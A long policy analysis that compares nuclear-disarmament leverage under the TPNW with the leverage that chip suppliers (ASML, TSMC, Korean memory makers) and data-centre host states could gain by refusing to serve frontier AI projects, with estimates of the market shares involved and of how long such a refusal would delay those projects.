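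However, the TPNW could match the NPT's membership year by year and still have far less influence over nuclear-armed states. The NPT allowed China and France to keep their weapons, whereas the TPNW would require both to destroy theirs. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain also backed the NPT from the beginning.

If stigma is working slowly, its effects should appear first in the umbrella states, whose governments answer to voters and have not built bombs. Interest among those governments has faded. Germany, the Netherlands and Norway sent observers to the 2022 meeting but not to the one in 2025. Supporters blame the war in Ukraine, probably correctly. But the treaty's appeal gives little leverage if it disappears whenever allies feel threatened. A fair test of the supporters' view would be whether these governments send observers again once they feel safer.

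Public opinion is also an unreliable sign of success, since Germany's government kept the American bombs in 2010 even though most Germans wanted them removed.

At the 2022 meeting, Germany's delegate, Rüdiger Bohn, said that with an "openly aggressive Russia" threatening Europe, Germany could not join the treaty because it "would collide with our membership in NATO including nuclear deterrence", Arms Control Today reported. Casey-Maslen answers the membership point well, since an ally can legally reject nuclear weapons and stay in NATO. Bohn's point about Russia is harder to answer. Of the 33 umbrella states, 32 rely on the United States, and most have free elections and a free press, so stigma is likely to weaken their nuclear arrangements long before it affects Russia's or North Korea's. If deterrence keeps the peace in Europe, partial success for the treaty could be worse than no success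 at all.

Supporters reject that premise. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* reports that the conference's declaration calls nuclear weapons "an acute and fundamental threat to the security of every state". On this view, Germany's reliance on American bombs adds to the danger it faces. The two sides disagree about how likely deterrence is to fail, and figures on membership or warheads can't resolve that. Even if supporters are right, they still have to explain how pressure on Germany would influence Russia.

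The objection that the ban undermines the NPT is weaker. Three NPT review conferences in a row have failed to agree on an outcome, but Flatoff and Kimball attribute the failures to other disputes. The United States blocked agreement in 2015, before the ban existed, over a proposed conference on weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Russia objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. In 2026 the main obstacle was a sentence about Iran that the United States insisted on keeping and Iran refused to accept.

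The ban also does not seem to be pushing states to seek nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor reports growing discussion of acquiring them in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, but all four are umbrella states that have stayed out of the TPNW, so it is hard to blame the treaty.

### The first Review Conference

The treaty's members met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 to review its first five years in force. The president was Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, which once built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. The conference adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

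The declaration attacks "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" and urges every remaining state to join. *核兵器は人類の脅威 なくす決意新たに* (洞口, 2026), from the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, is the fullest press account. It reports that the declaration also describes the TPNW as an indispensable part of the disarmament system and calls on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in effective control of any decision to use nuclear weapons as they bring artificial intelligence into command and early-warning systems.

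The members could agree on all this because the states that disagree stayed away. At the NPT conference in May, where the nuclear powers were present, diplomats spent four weeks on an eight-page draft and failed to reach consensus. The members had already renounced nuclear weapons, so their unanimous rejection of deterrence makes their position clearer but does not show that any nuclear power has changed its mind.

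Much of the conference's practical work concerned victims. It set up a voluntary mechanism to match affected countries with those willing to help, and a special committee to work out how an international trust fund might operate. Perera adds that it adopted guidelines on helping victims in ways that take account of age and gender, and made the treaty's 15-member Scientific Advisory Group permanent. BASIC had warned before the meeting that too much attention to procedure could delay real help. That concern applies to the trust fund, which will have to wait while the committee designs it.

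nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026), which carries a summary by Melissa Parke, ICAN's director, reports that more countries took part in the review than in any earlier meeting. Forty-six states came as observers, up from the 31 that Arms Control Today counted in March 2025 and the 34 that NTI counted in 2022. The increase is less of an advance than it seems, because some of the 46 had already committed themselves to the treaty by signing it, and signatories attend as observers until they ratify.

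Japan stayed away again. Australia may have been a partial exception among American allies, since 川崎 reported beforehand that the deputy speaker of its lower house would attend as an observer. The conference also agreed on a work plan for recruiting members, and Perera reports that Djibouti, Madagascar and Mozambique indicated they would join soon. None of the three is an umbrella state, so their joining would enlarge the treaty's membership without ending any of the known help that umbrella states give to nuclear arsenals.

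The conference seems to have done little to clarify what members must refuse. Neither 洞口 nor nuclear-news mentions any decision on the meaning of assistance, on transit or on financing. These questions were not among the main themes that 川崎 (2026), in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*, expected the conference to discuss, which were membership, aid to victims, verification of disarmament, gender and scientific advice. The new mechanism for "assistance" concerns aid to victims, not the ban on helping weapons programmes.

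Each member must still decide for itself whether a general loan to a missile maker or a port call by a missile submarine breaks the treaty, unless the text of one of the nine decisions deals with these questions. So a strict member may refuse help that a more lenient one still gives. The members' next scheduled chance to agree on common rules is their fourth meeting, which Indonesia will chair in New York from 27 November to 1 December 2028.

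## Chips and chipmaking equipment: which suppliers of frontier AI could refuse

Frontier AI projects rely on foreign suppliers far more than nuclear arsenals do. American companies design nearly all the chips used by the leading American projects, but they depend on machines from the Netherlands, factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea, and materials and tools from Japan. A government in any of these places could order its companies to stop supplying. Whether it gained anything would depend on how soon the loss affected the projects and how the United States responded.

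### From design to data centre

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design most AI chips. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry builds layers of tiny circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, then cuts the wafer into small rectangles called dies.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has about 90% of the world's capacity for making advanced chips, according to the research group Epoch AI. Its only serious rivals are Samsung and Intel. Both brought newest-generation chips to market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But customers also need large volumes, and TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) describes both rivals as lagging in the previous generation, which many current AI chips use.

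To print the finest circuits, foundries use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which projects the pattern onto the wafer with light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines can do some of the same work by exposing a wafer several times, but this is slower and spoils more chips. ASML buys all its optics from the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT, according to a review on the blog longform.social of ASML's annual report, so Germany could also stop production of the machines.

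Japanese companies supply many different chipmaking products. They lead the market for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which lithography machines print the chip's pattern, and one of them, Tokyo Electron, makes equipment that coats, etches and cleans wafers.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung had 50% and 33% of the market, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Micron, an American company, had 18%. The combined Korean share was four percentage points higher than a year earlier.

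The last difficult step is advanced packaging, in which a manufacturer joins the processor and its memory on a single base. Most AI chips go through a TSMC process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Other companies then build the packaged chips into servers and ship them to data centres.

### What each supplier could withhold

The replacement times below are rough estimates of how long rivals would need to match the refusing state's present output. They are probably too short, because demand would keep growing in the meantime.

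| Stage and refusing state | Current share | Nearest substitute | Estimated replacement time | What the refusing state would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography, Netherlands | 100% | Older DUV machines | Ten years or more | About €4 billion a quarter in machine sales, plus servicing |
| Advanced fabrication, Taiwan | About 90% | Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants in Arizona | Three to six years | About $33 billion a year from Nvidia alone |
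| Advanced packaging, Taiwan | Largest supplier; no published share | Amkor and Intel | About two years | Packaging fees, and orders for dies that nobody else can package |
| High-bandwidth memory, South Korea | 83% | Micron | Two and a half years or more | At least $5.5 billion a quarter, partly recoverable |
| Materials and tools, Japan | Varies by product | Korean, European and American makers | Months to several years | Varies by product |

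ASML would be the hardest of these suppliers to replace. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. A large and determined programme might be faster, but ten years would be an optimistic estimate.

Fabrication should take less time to replace because rivals already exist and TSMC is building abroad. One Arizona plant is in production, and TSMC planned to start installing equipment in a second in late 2026, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. But even TSMC has struggled to expand quickly enough. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC now builds or converts nine factory phases a year, up from an average of four, but the research firm SemiAnalysis still finds that its capacity falls short of demand.

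Packaging capacity can grow faster. Epoch AI's figures imply that TSMC's CoWoS output rose nearly fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. TrendForce says overflow orders are already going to Amkor, Intel and SPIL. SPIL is Taiwanese, however, so a serious refusal by Taiwan would include it.

The estimate for memory is based on Micron's 18% share of the market. To replace all of today's supply, Micron would have to produce about five and a half times as much as it does now. That would take two and a half years if it doubled its output every year, which would be very fast.

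Japan tried a refusal of this kind in 2019, when it restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. South Korea responded by developing its own supply (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). The restriction thus weakened Japan's hold over South Korea. Lithography machines are harder to replace than chemicals, but a customer refused them would have the same incentive to find a substitute.

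Refusing would cost some states far more than others. ASML sold €6.3 billion worth of machines in the first quarter of 2026, two-thirds of it EUV, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Nearly every factory that can make advanced AI chips uses EUV, so a refusal that covered them all would cost the company most of those sales. For Taiwan, *The Reordering To AI/HPC*, by the consultancy Creative Strategies, forecasts that Nvidia will provide 22% of TSMC's revenue in 2026.

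South Korea might lose little by refusing to supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM brought SK Hynix about $5.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025, going by figures from Counterpoint Research (2025). But ordinary memory has since become so scarce that it sells for nearly as much as HBM, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*. A Korean company that stopped making HBM could therefore switch much of its capacity to ordinary memory and recover a good part of the income. This would hold only while the shortage lasted, and it leaves out any losses from American retaliation.

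South Korea could also target its refusal more precisely than the Netherlands could. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced dies. Withholding HBM or packaging would therefore hurt AI projects and hardly anyone else, while withholding EUV machines would also hurt the makers of phones and laptops. ASML doesn't sell to AI projects, so the Netherlands would have to refuse chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea to put pressure on a laboratory in California.

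The 12% figure weakens the Dutch position in another way. If advanced dies became scarce, AI companies could outbid phone makers for them. At the 2025 proportions, AI chip production could have grown about eightfold before it used up every advanced die, provided there was enough memory and packaging. There is probably less room for growth now, since AI has taken a growing share of TSMC's output.

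### How fast a project would fall behind

If all these suppliers stopped deliveries on the same day, data centres would keep running on the chips they already have. AI chips typically last three to six years, according to Epoch AI. Existing models would also remain usable. Barnett observes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards.

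The damage from a refusal comes from lost growth. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by January 2026 the world had installed the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, the Nvidia chips that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that this stock tripled in 2025. In October 2026 it found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

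If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock will end up growing at that rate too. Suppose it multiplies by *g* each year. A project that would have kept pace but receives nothing for *t* years then has

share of the compute it would otherwise have had = 1/*gᵗ*.

If *g* is 2.5, a nine-month halt leaves the project with half the compute it would otherwise have had, a one-year halt leaves it with 40%, and a two-year halt with 16%. A faster-growing project loses more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate a one-year halt would leave it with a quarter of what it had expected.

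Wear would add little to the effect of a halt at first, because so much of the stock is new. When a stock grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of its chips are less than a year old. If chips last three years, about 10% of the stock would wear out in the first year of a halt and 36% within two years. If they last six years, about 2% would wear out within two years.

A project with 40% of its expected compute would not be 60% behind in what its AI can do, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose compute normally grows by a factor *c* a year and efficiency by a factor *a*, and that the two multiply. After a halt lasting *T*, the project's delay is

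delay = *T* × ln *c* / (ln *c* + ln *a*).

If *c* is 2.5, a one-year halt delays the project by about five and a half months when *a* is 3 and about two months when *a* is 60.

Both results assume that researchers keep finding efficiencies at the usual pace, which seems optimistic, since they need compute for their experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a rule that is less favourable to the project. It measures AI by the length of the tasks a model can complete and assumes that growth in this length is proportional to growth in compute. Under this rule, AI would make no progress if compute stopped growing, so a one-year halt would delay the project by a full year. A year without deliveries would therefore likely cause a delay of between two and twelve months, probably in the upper half of that range.

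A leading project that lost its supply of new chips could keep growing for a while by taking over chips that others use, because frontier laboratories do not yet use most of the world's AI compute. If everyone else were willing to sell or rent, a hypothetical project that started with a tenth of the total could quadruple its compute every year for about 20 months before there was none left to take. In practice, the price would rise steeply long before then. But five American companies owned 71% of the compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of them, such as Google, run frontier projects and can reassign their own chips instead of buying or renting more.

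Stockpiling before a refusal would be harder, because AI companies already want more chips than they can buy. The American think tank CNAS (2026) says they "can't get enough of them", and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said that data centres are short of chips, not power, according to the newsletter Stratechery.

How soon deliveries fall depends on where in the supply chain the refusal comes. Chips are packaged roughly eight weeks before they ship, and the memory has to arrive before that. If South Korea stopped exporting HBM, shipments of AI chips would start to fall after about two months, or later if stocks of memory made up the shortfall. Foundries make the processor dies about 16 weeks before shipment, so if TSMC stopped making them but kept packaging those it had finished, shipments would start to fall after about four months.

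A refusal to export EUV machines would take much longer to have an effect, because foundries could keep using the machines they have. If AI chip output stopped growing on the day of the refusal, after one year the world would still have 77% of the compute it would otherwise have had, and after two years 45%. The actual loss would be smaller, since foundries would still be bringing recently delivered machines into use and could switch capacity from phone chips to AI chips. The Netherlands would get faster results by withdrawing ASML's engineers. Servicing and upgrading installed machines brought in €8.2 billion of the company's €32.7 billion in sales in 2025 (ASML, 2026), which gives some idea of how much help chipmakers need to keep them running.

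### Holding a chokepoint without controlling it

The Netherlands has restricted lithography exports several times, always against China and usually under American pressure. It reached a deal with the United States in January 2023 to limit exports of key chipmaking tools, and its trade minister announced the measures that March, The Verge reported. The United States later regulated two more ASML tools without Dutch agreement. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own licensing to those tools, a decision that the trade minister, Reinette Klever, said was "for our safety". This returned control over the exports to the Dutch government and aligned its policy with American policy, according to Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024).

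The United States could regulate Dutch machines because of the *foreign direct product rule*. Export controls normally apply to goods leaving a country's own territory, but under this rule the United States also claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in plants that rely on them. A machine shipped from the Netherlands to China may therefore need an American licence. A separate rule covers foreign goods that contain American parts, usually only if those parts exceed a set percentage of the goods' value.

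A bill now before Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), would extend this authority. It would give allies 150 days, extendable once by up to 90 days, to match American restrictions on exports to China and other countries of concern. If an ally did not comply, the United States would impose the restrictions on that ally's companies itself. The bill covers any foreign product with American content, and Tom's Hardware notes that virtually every advanced chipmaking tool contains some American technology. The bill would also deny licences for servicing machines that Chinese factories already own.

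The Dutch government objects to the US bill to curb ASML's sales to China. In May, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in written answers that each country is responsible for its own export controls (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel*, 2026). In June he took these concerns to the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Sterling and Alper, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*). By November he was telling parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*, 2026). If the bill passes, the Dutch will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the European Union, according to an article in China's state-run Global Times that cites Reuters (Ma, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on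 ASML*, 2026).

In early December, supporters of the MATCH Act were trying to attach it to the annual defence act. JPMorgan estimates that the restrictions could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). ASML could absorb that loss, since its sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Refusing to supply the chipmakers that serve American AI projects would cost it far more.

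The United States can use the foreign direct product rule to forbid an export, but the rule does not oblige ASML to supply anyone. If the Dutch government stopped shipments of EUV machines to Taiwan, an American licence could not override that decision, and the United States would have to persuade the Dutch government or retaliate.

Washington could retaliate by withholding parts. The MATCH bill would let it control foreign machines indirectly, by restricting what their makers may do with essential American components. ASML could not build its machines without such components. But threatening to stop production would make little sense against a Dutch government that had already stopped exports of the machines, and American chipmakers need the machines too. Washington would probably prefer to put pressure on another part of the Dutch economy.

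The Dutch government would also need a legal basis for refusing. Sjoerdsma told parliament that Dutch and European export policy treats all countries alike and judges each licence application on its merits, and that an export control is not an export ban. A blanket refusal to supply makers of AI chips would fit badly with that policy. But the minister also said that national security is decisive in export control and that each country decides for itself what its security requires. A government convinced that superintelligence threatened the Netherlands could use that argument to justify refusing.

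Security dependence constrains these states more than the law does. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are under the American nuclear umbrella. Taiwan has no formal alliance with the United States but would need American help more than any of them if China attacked.

Taiwan makes nearly all the world's most advanced chips, and many people see this as a "silicon shield" that deters China and gives the United States a reason to protect the island, AFP (2025) reported. If Taiwan stopped supplying American AI companies, it would remove much of that reason. New Zealand lost an American security guarantee after refusing a ship visit, but no neighbour was threatening to invade it. Taiwan could not risk losing American protection for a concession on AI, except perhaps if it thought superintelligence was as dangerous as an invasion.

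Taiwan's leverage may also be shrinking. Its companies have promised $250 billion of direct investment in the United States, much of it probably from TSMC. AmCham Taiwan's *How Long Can Taiwan Ride the AI Wave?* (2026) quotes J. Travis Mosier, a former Commerce Department official, who says TSMC wants to strengthen relations with its "key benefactor". Mosier expects TSMC to keep its "crown jewels" in Taiwan while a growing share of its output moves to Arizona. Taiwan's government could not realistically close a Taiwanese-owned factory there. As of May 2026, TSMC had not built an advanced packaging plant in Arizona, though it expected to start work on one that year. For now, a refusal to package chips in Taiwan would therefore affect Arizona's output as well.

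### How much leverage the suppliers have

Several works published in 2026 argue that small suppliers can have considerable influence. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) advises states to become indispensable in one segment of the supply chain and calls ASML's position a bargaining chip for the Netherlands. Liu argues that a country's leverage can far exceed its diplomatic weight. Barnett finds that monitoring and controlling the production of new AI chips is practical because so few factories make them, and that it is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold, but does not argue for refusal by suppliers.

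The chip shortage strengthens this argument because a buyer that loses one supplier cannot easily replace it. In 2026 the other suppliers have mostly sold what they can make. If South Korea refused, around 80% of demand would be unmet at first, and a project could turn only to Micron. This would put South Korea in a stronger position than all but a few suppliers to nuclear weapons programmes have had.

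Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that the American technology industry depends on European, Japanese and Korean lithography, memory, wafers and other materials, but says these positions "should not be treated as instruments of pressure" because that would invite a confrontation. Even a milder attempt by these countries to build AI capacity together could lead Washington to put conditions on exports of advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs or use security relationships to discourage them.

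These threats are credible because the suppliers are also customers. Japan's Noetra project, which is building AI models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, all exposed to American export controls. The United States can also cut off access to the models themselves, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

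American diplomacy also makes a joint refusal less likely. Japan, South Korea and the European Union have all signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which says that signatories cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. Nobody outside the department seems to know whether it sent the letter. An agreement among suppliers to withhold chips from American projects would directly conflict with those expectations.

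Brookings is right about the danger of retaliation, but that danger does not mean the suppliers have little leverage. The United States also has reason to be careful, because it would be threatening companies its AI industry depends on, and each month of a dispute would slow the growth of its AI projects. Retaliation would be most effective against a state acting alone. It would be much harder to use against the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan together, though these governments have shown no sign of wanting to act together for this purpose.

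South Korea probably has the most usable leverage. It makes a large share of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which few others make and which goes almost entirely into AI chips. A refusal would take effect within months, and sales of ordinary memory would replace some of the lost income. But South Korea borders North Korea and depends on the United States for protection. The Netherlands is safer and has a better-known monopoly, on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, but its refusal would take longer to have an effect and would hurt many industries besides AI.

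Supplier governments' own aims may be the largest obstacle to refusal. Chatham House and Brookings both want these governments to use their position to get more AI on better terms. Chatham House suggests that they offer their specialised products to frontier AI companies in return for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or compute, and Brookings wants them to have more AI capacity of their own. A government that wanted frontier projects to slow down or accept limits would have to risk the access that most other suppliers are trying to secure.

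## Land, electricity and investment: which hosts of frontier AI could refuse

States that make no chips may still have something to withhold from frontier AI projects. Gulf monarchies offer land and electricity, Nordic countries offer cheap energy, and sovereign wealth funds offer money. Most of them would be easier to replace than ASML or TSMC, but a few plan sites large enough that refusing to host would matter.

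### Where the computing power is

Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records show where they go next. From these records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined.

The share of new compute going to countries other than the United States and China seems to be shrinking. The United States took 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research. If China's share was still about 10%, the rest of the world got about 12%.

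These figures are rough. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because China discloses little. Some chips also move on from the country that first imports them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled, so some of the computing capacity that Malaysia appears to host may be in China.

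Countries other than the two leaders each have little compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, puts the European Union's share at less than 5%. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no large site known to be operating when the study came out in June.

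A government doesn't necessarily control the data centres on its soil. Customers can use a distant data centre through cloud services, so its location does not determine who benefits from it, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compare where AI supply companies have their headquarters with where they operate. Swiss companies fill nine positions in the supply chain, but only one of the activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with its own companies filling one position and four located on its territory. Liu and Turobov point out that neither a company's headquarters nor its operations in a country are enough to give that country's government control.

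### The largest foreign sites

The biggest plans outside the United States and China are in the Gulf.

| Host | Plan | Progress | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 gigawatts (GW) in and around Abu Dhabi | 200 megawatts (MW) built, not yet running | G42, an Emirati company, with American partners |
| Saudi Arabia | More than 6 GW | On schedule, according to the company | Humain, backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund |
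| France | Gigawatt-scale site costing over $30 billion | Planned | French and Emirati investors |
| European Union | Up to five sites with about 100,000 chips each | No construction by June 2026 | European Commission |

A gigawatt is the output of a typical nuclear power station, and 5 GW is more than London uses on average. The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi project in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described its first gigawatt, OpenAI's Stargate UAE, as part of the largest such deployment outside the United States. The deal would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a paper for the think tank CNAS.

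In December 2026 Khazna, G42's data centre company, announced that it had finished the first two buildings at the UAE-US AI campus and was starting to commission them (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). Khazna is also about to deliver a 100 MW AI data centre in Ajman, another emirate (Nagraj 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*).

The Abu Dhabi buildings are still a small part of the world total. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, ran about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 MW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power used by AI computing worldwide at tens of gigawatts, so 200 MW is at most 1% of it. The full 5 GW in Abu Dhabi would be at most 5% of the 100 GW or more that AI data centres may use by 2030. American sites are growing too. Oracle is filling one in New Mexico with chips for OpenAI, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*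 projects that by late 2028 it will hold the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s, about a third of the AI computing capacity installed worldwide in January 2026.

Saudi Arabia has announced more capacity than the UAE but is still looking for money. Humain wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah.

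Other countries are competing to attract data centres, which makes it easier for a developer to leave a country that turns against them. India offers data centre operators a 20-year tax holiday, although one American company took six years to open a 100 MW site in Mumbai after buying the land. Norway and its Nordic neighbours offer lightly taxed energy and quick permits.

### What a host can switch off

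A state has wide legal powers over a data centre on its territory. It can tax the operator, inspect the site, decide who may use the computers and require companies to keep certain data in the country. It can also refuse planning permission or a grid connection. In the UAE, officials can direct state-owned utilities to serve AI sites first, and could presumably tell them to stop.

A host government can stop the machines in a data centre, but, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge, it does not automatically control the models that a foreign company trains there. If it seized the site, it could do little with the machines on its own, because the chips would age and its copies of the models would fall behind without updates from their developer.

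Phillips-Robins and colleagues still expect hosting to give states influence. They compare a group of large hosts to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and think that a host with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real harm if it could credibly take that compute offline. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli 2026), an essay for the Abu Dhabi research centre TRENDS, also argues that states with land and energy can use them to bargain with the United States and China.

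The financial cost would certainly be real. A 100 MW site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at current prices, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so a host that shut 5 GW would cost the operators about $10 billion a month. The delay to AI development would be less impressive. Suppose the world's compute multiplies by *g* each year and a host removes a share *s* of it for good. If everyone else goes on building at the usual rate, the world falls behind by

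setback in years = −ln(1 − *s*) / ln *g*.

If *g* is 2.5, the growth rate used earlier for chip sales, losing 5% of the total sets the world back by about three weeks, and losing 9% by less than six. If every country except the United States and China switched off its AI data centres, the total would fall by 18% and the setback would be about eleven weeks.

A single project could lose more, because it may depend heavily on one host. If a developer's computing power was growing fourfold a year and a third of it was in one country, losing that third would set the developer back by about three and a half months. Hosts should therefore look at their share of a particular project, since a country with 2% of the world's compute might have little influence in general but a great deal over one company.

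These estimates treat the chips as lost, but a company with some warning could ship them elsewhere. Whether other sites would have the power to run them is disputed. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said that the company's biggest problem is a shortage of power, while TSMC's C.C. Wei says data centres are short of chips. Both may be right about different places. If power is short elsewhere, the host's electricity is a scarce resource, and chips removed from its territory could sit in a warehouse for months, but if other sites have spare power, the chips could be back in use soon after they arrived.

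A successful refusal would also encourage construction elsewhere. If the refusal made computing scarce enough to raise a rival data centre's revenue by 5%, its value would rise by about 8.5%, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimates. OPEC has the same problem when high oil prices bring in new producers, but finding and developing an oilfield takes longer than building a data centre.

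### Training can move, but some services cannot

A company can train a model wherever it has enough chips and power, since users don't need to know where the training took place. Once the model is in use, distance can matter, because self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation need quick answers and a distant data centre delays them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say this delay, called latency, is unimportant for most uses of AI today, but they expect it to matter more. Privacy and data sovereignty laws also require companies to do some of the work inside the country where those laws apply.

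A country with many AI customers can refuse to host the data centres that serve them, which a developer cannot easily move. But its own customers would suffer first. If Germany closed the data centres that served its factories, the factories would lose their AI, while the developer would lose only part of one market. A government worried about superintelligence would mainly want to slow training, which is the work a company could most easily move to another country.

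American strategists also want to keep the most important training away from hosts that might interfere with it. Egan advises the United States to keep frontier training at home and in its closest allies, with Australia and Britain as trusted partners, and to offer other countries less powerful facilities. If Washington follows this advice, the UAE may host a large volume of routine AI work but have little leverage over frontier training. Australia and Britain would have more leverage but could find it harder to use, because both rely on the United States for their security.

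### Campuses and nuclear bases

The United States could manage without either the bombs it keeps in Europe or the new data centres in Abu Dhabi. The bombs matter mainly for NATO's politics, whereas a data centre is useful only while it is running. At full capacity, the 200 MW of data centres in Abu Dhabi could earn almost $400 million a month, so their owners would lose revenue as soon as they closed.

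The host of a data centre also has more physical control than the host of nuclear bombs. American personnel guard the bombs at Büchel, and Germany has no switch that would disable them. An Emirati company is building the Abu Dhabi campus, and the UAE could cut power to the site.

Servers can travel by air, as bombs can, and a replacement site would probably take less time than the four years or more that a new nuclear base might need. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how long a typical large data centre takes from approval to first operation:

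| Country | Months |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

These figures leave out early planning and the year or so that a site may need to reach full capacity. Build times also vary widely. OpenAI's first phase at Abilene took only thirteen months, and Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. If the UAE closed a finished site, a company might therefore need two or three years to replace it fully in the United States. Frontier AI could change a great deal in that time, so the delay would matter more than the same wait for a new bomb vault.

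Refusing before construction starts would do the developer much less harm. Phillips-Robins and colleagues value a 100 MW American data centre at roughly $10 billion over its life and find an Emirati one worth 3.5% more, mostly because it opens sooner. If the UAE refused and the developer built in Texas instead, the developer would lose about $350 million. At 5 GW, the loss would be around $17.5 billion. But in the same model a one-year delay costs 5.5% of a site's value, so the developer would lose more by waiting a year for the UAE to change its mind than by building in Texas.

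War has since made building there less attractive. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain, and it has threatened OpenAI's site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an Emirati data centre would be worth 1.7% less than an American one if the war is short and 7.8% less if it is long. On those figures, a developer refused by the UAE would gain by building in America instead. They call their conclusions tentative, and their model does not account for a general shortage of American sites. Such a shortage may explain why companies keep building in the Gulf.

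In response to the threat from Iran, the UAE is replacing its planned ten-square-mile campus with a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Dispersal should protect the computers, but the Emirati government could still switch them off. Its willingness to keep building after an attack also suggests that it wants them badly.

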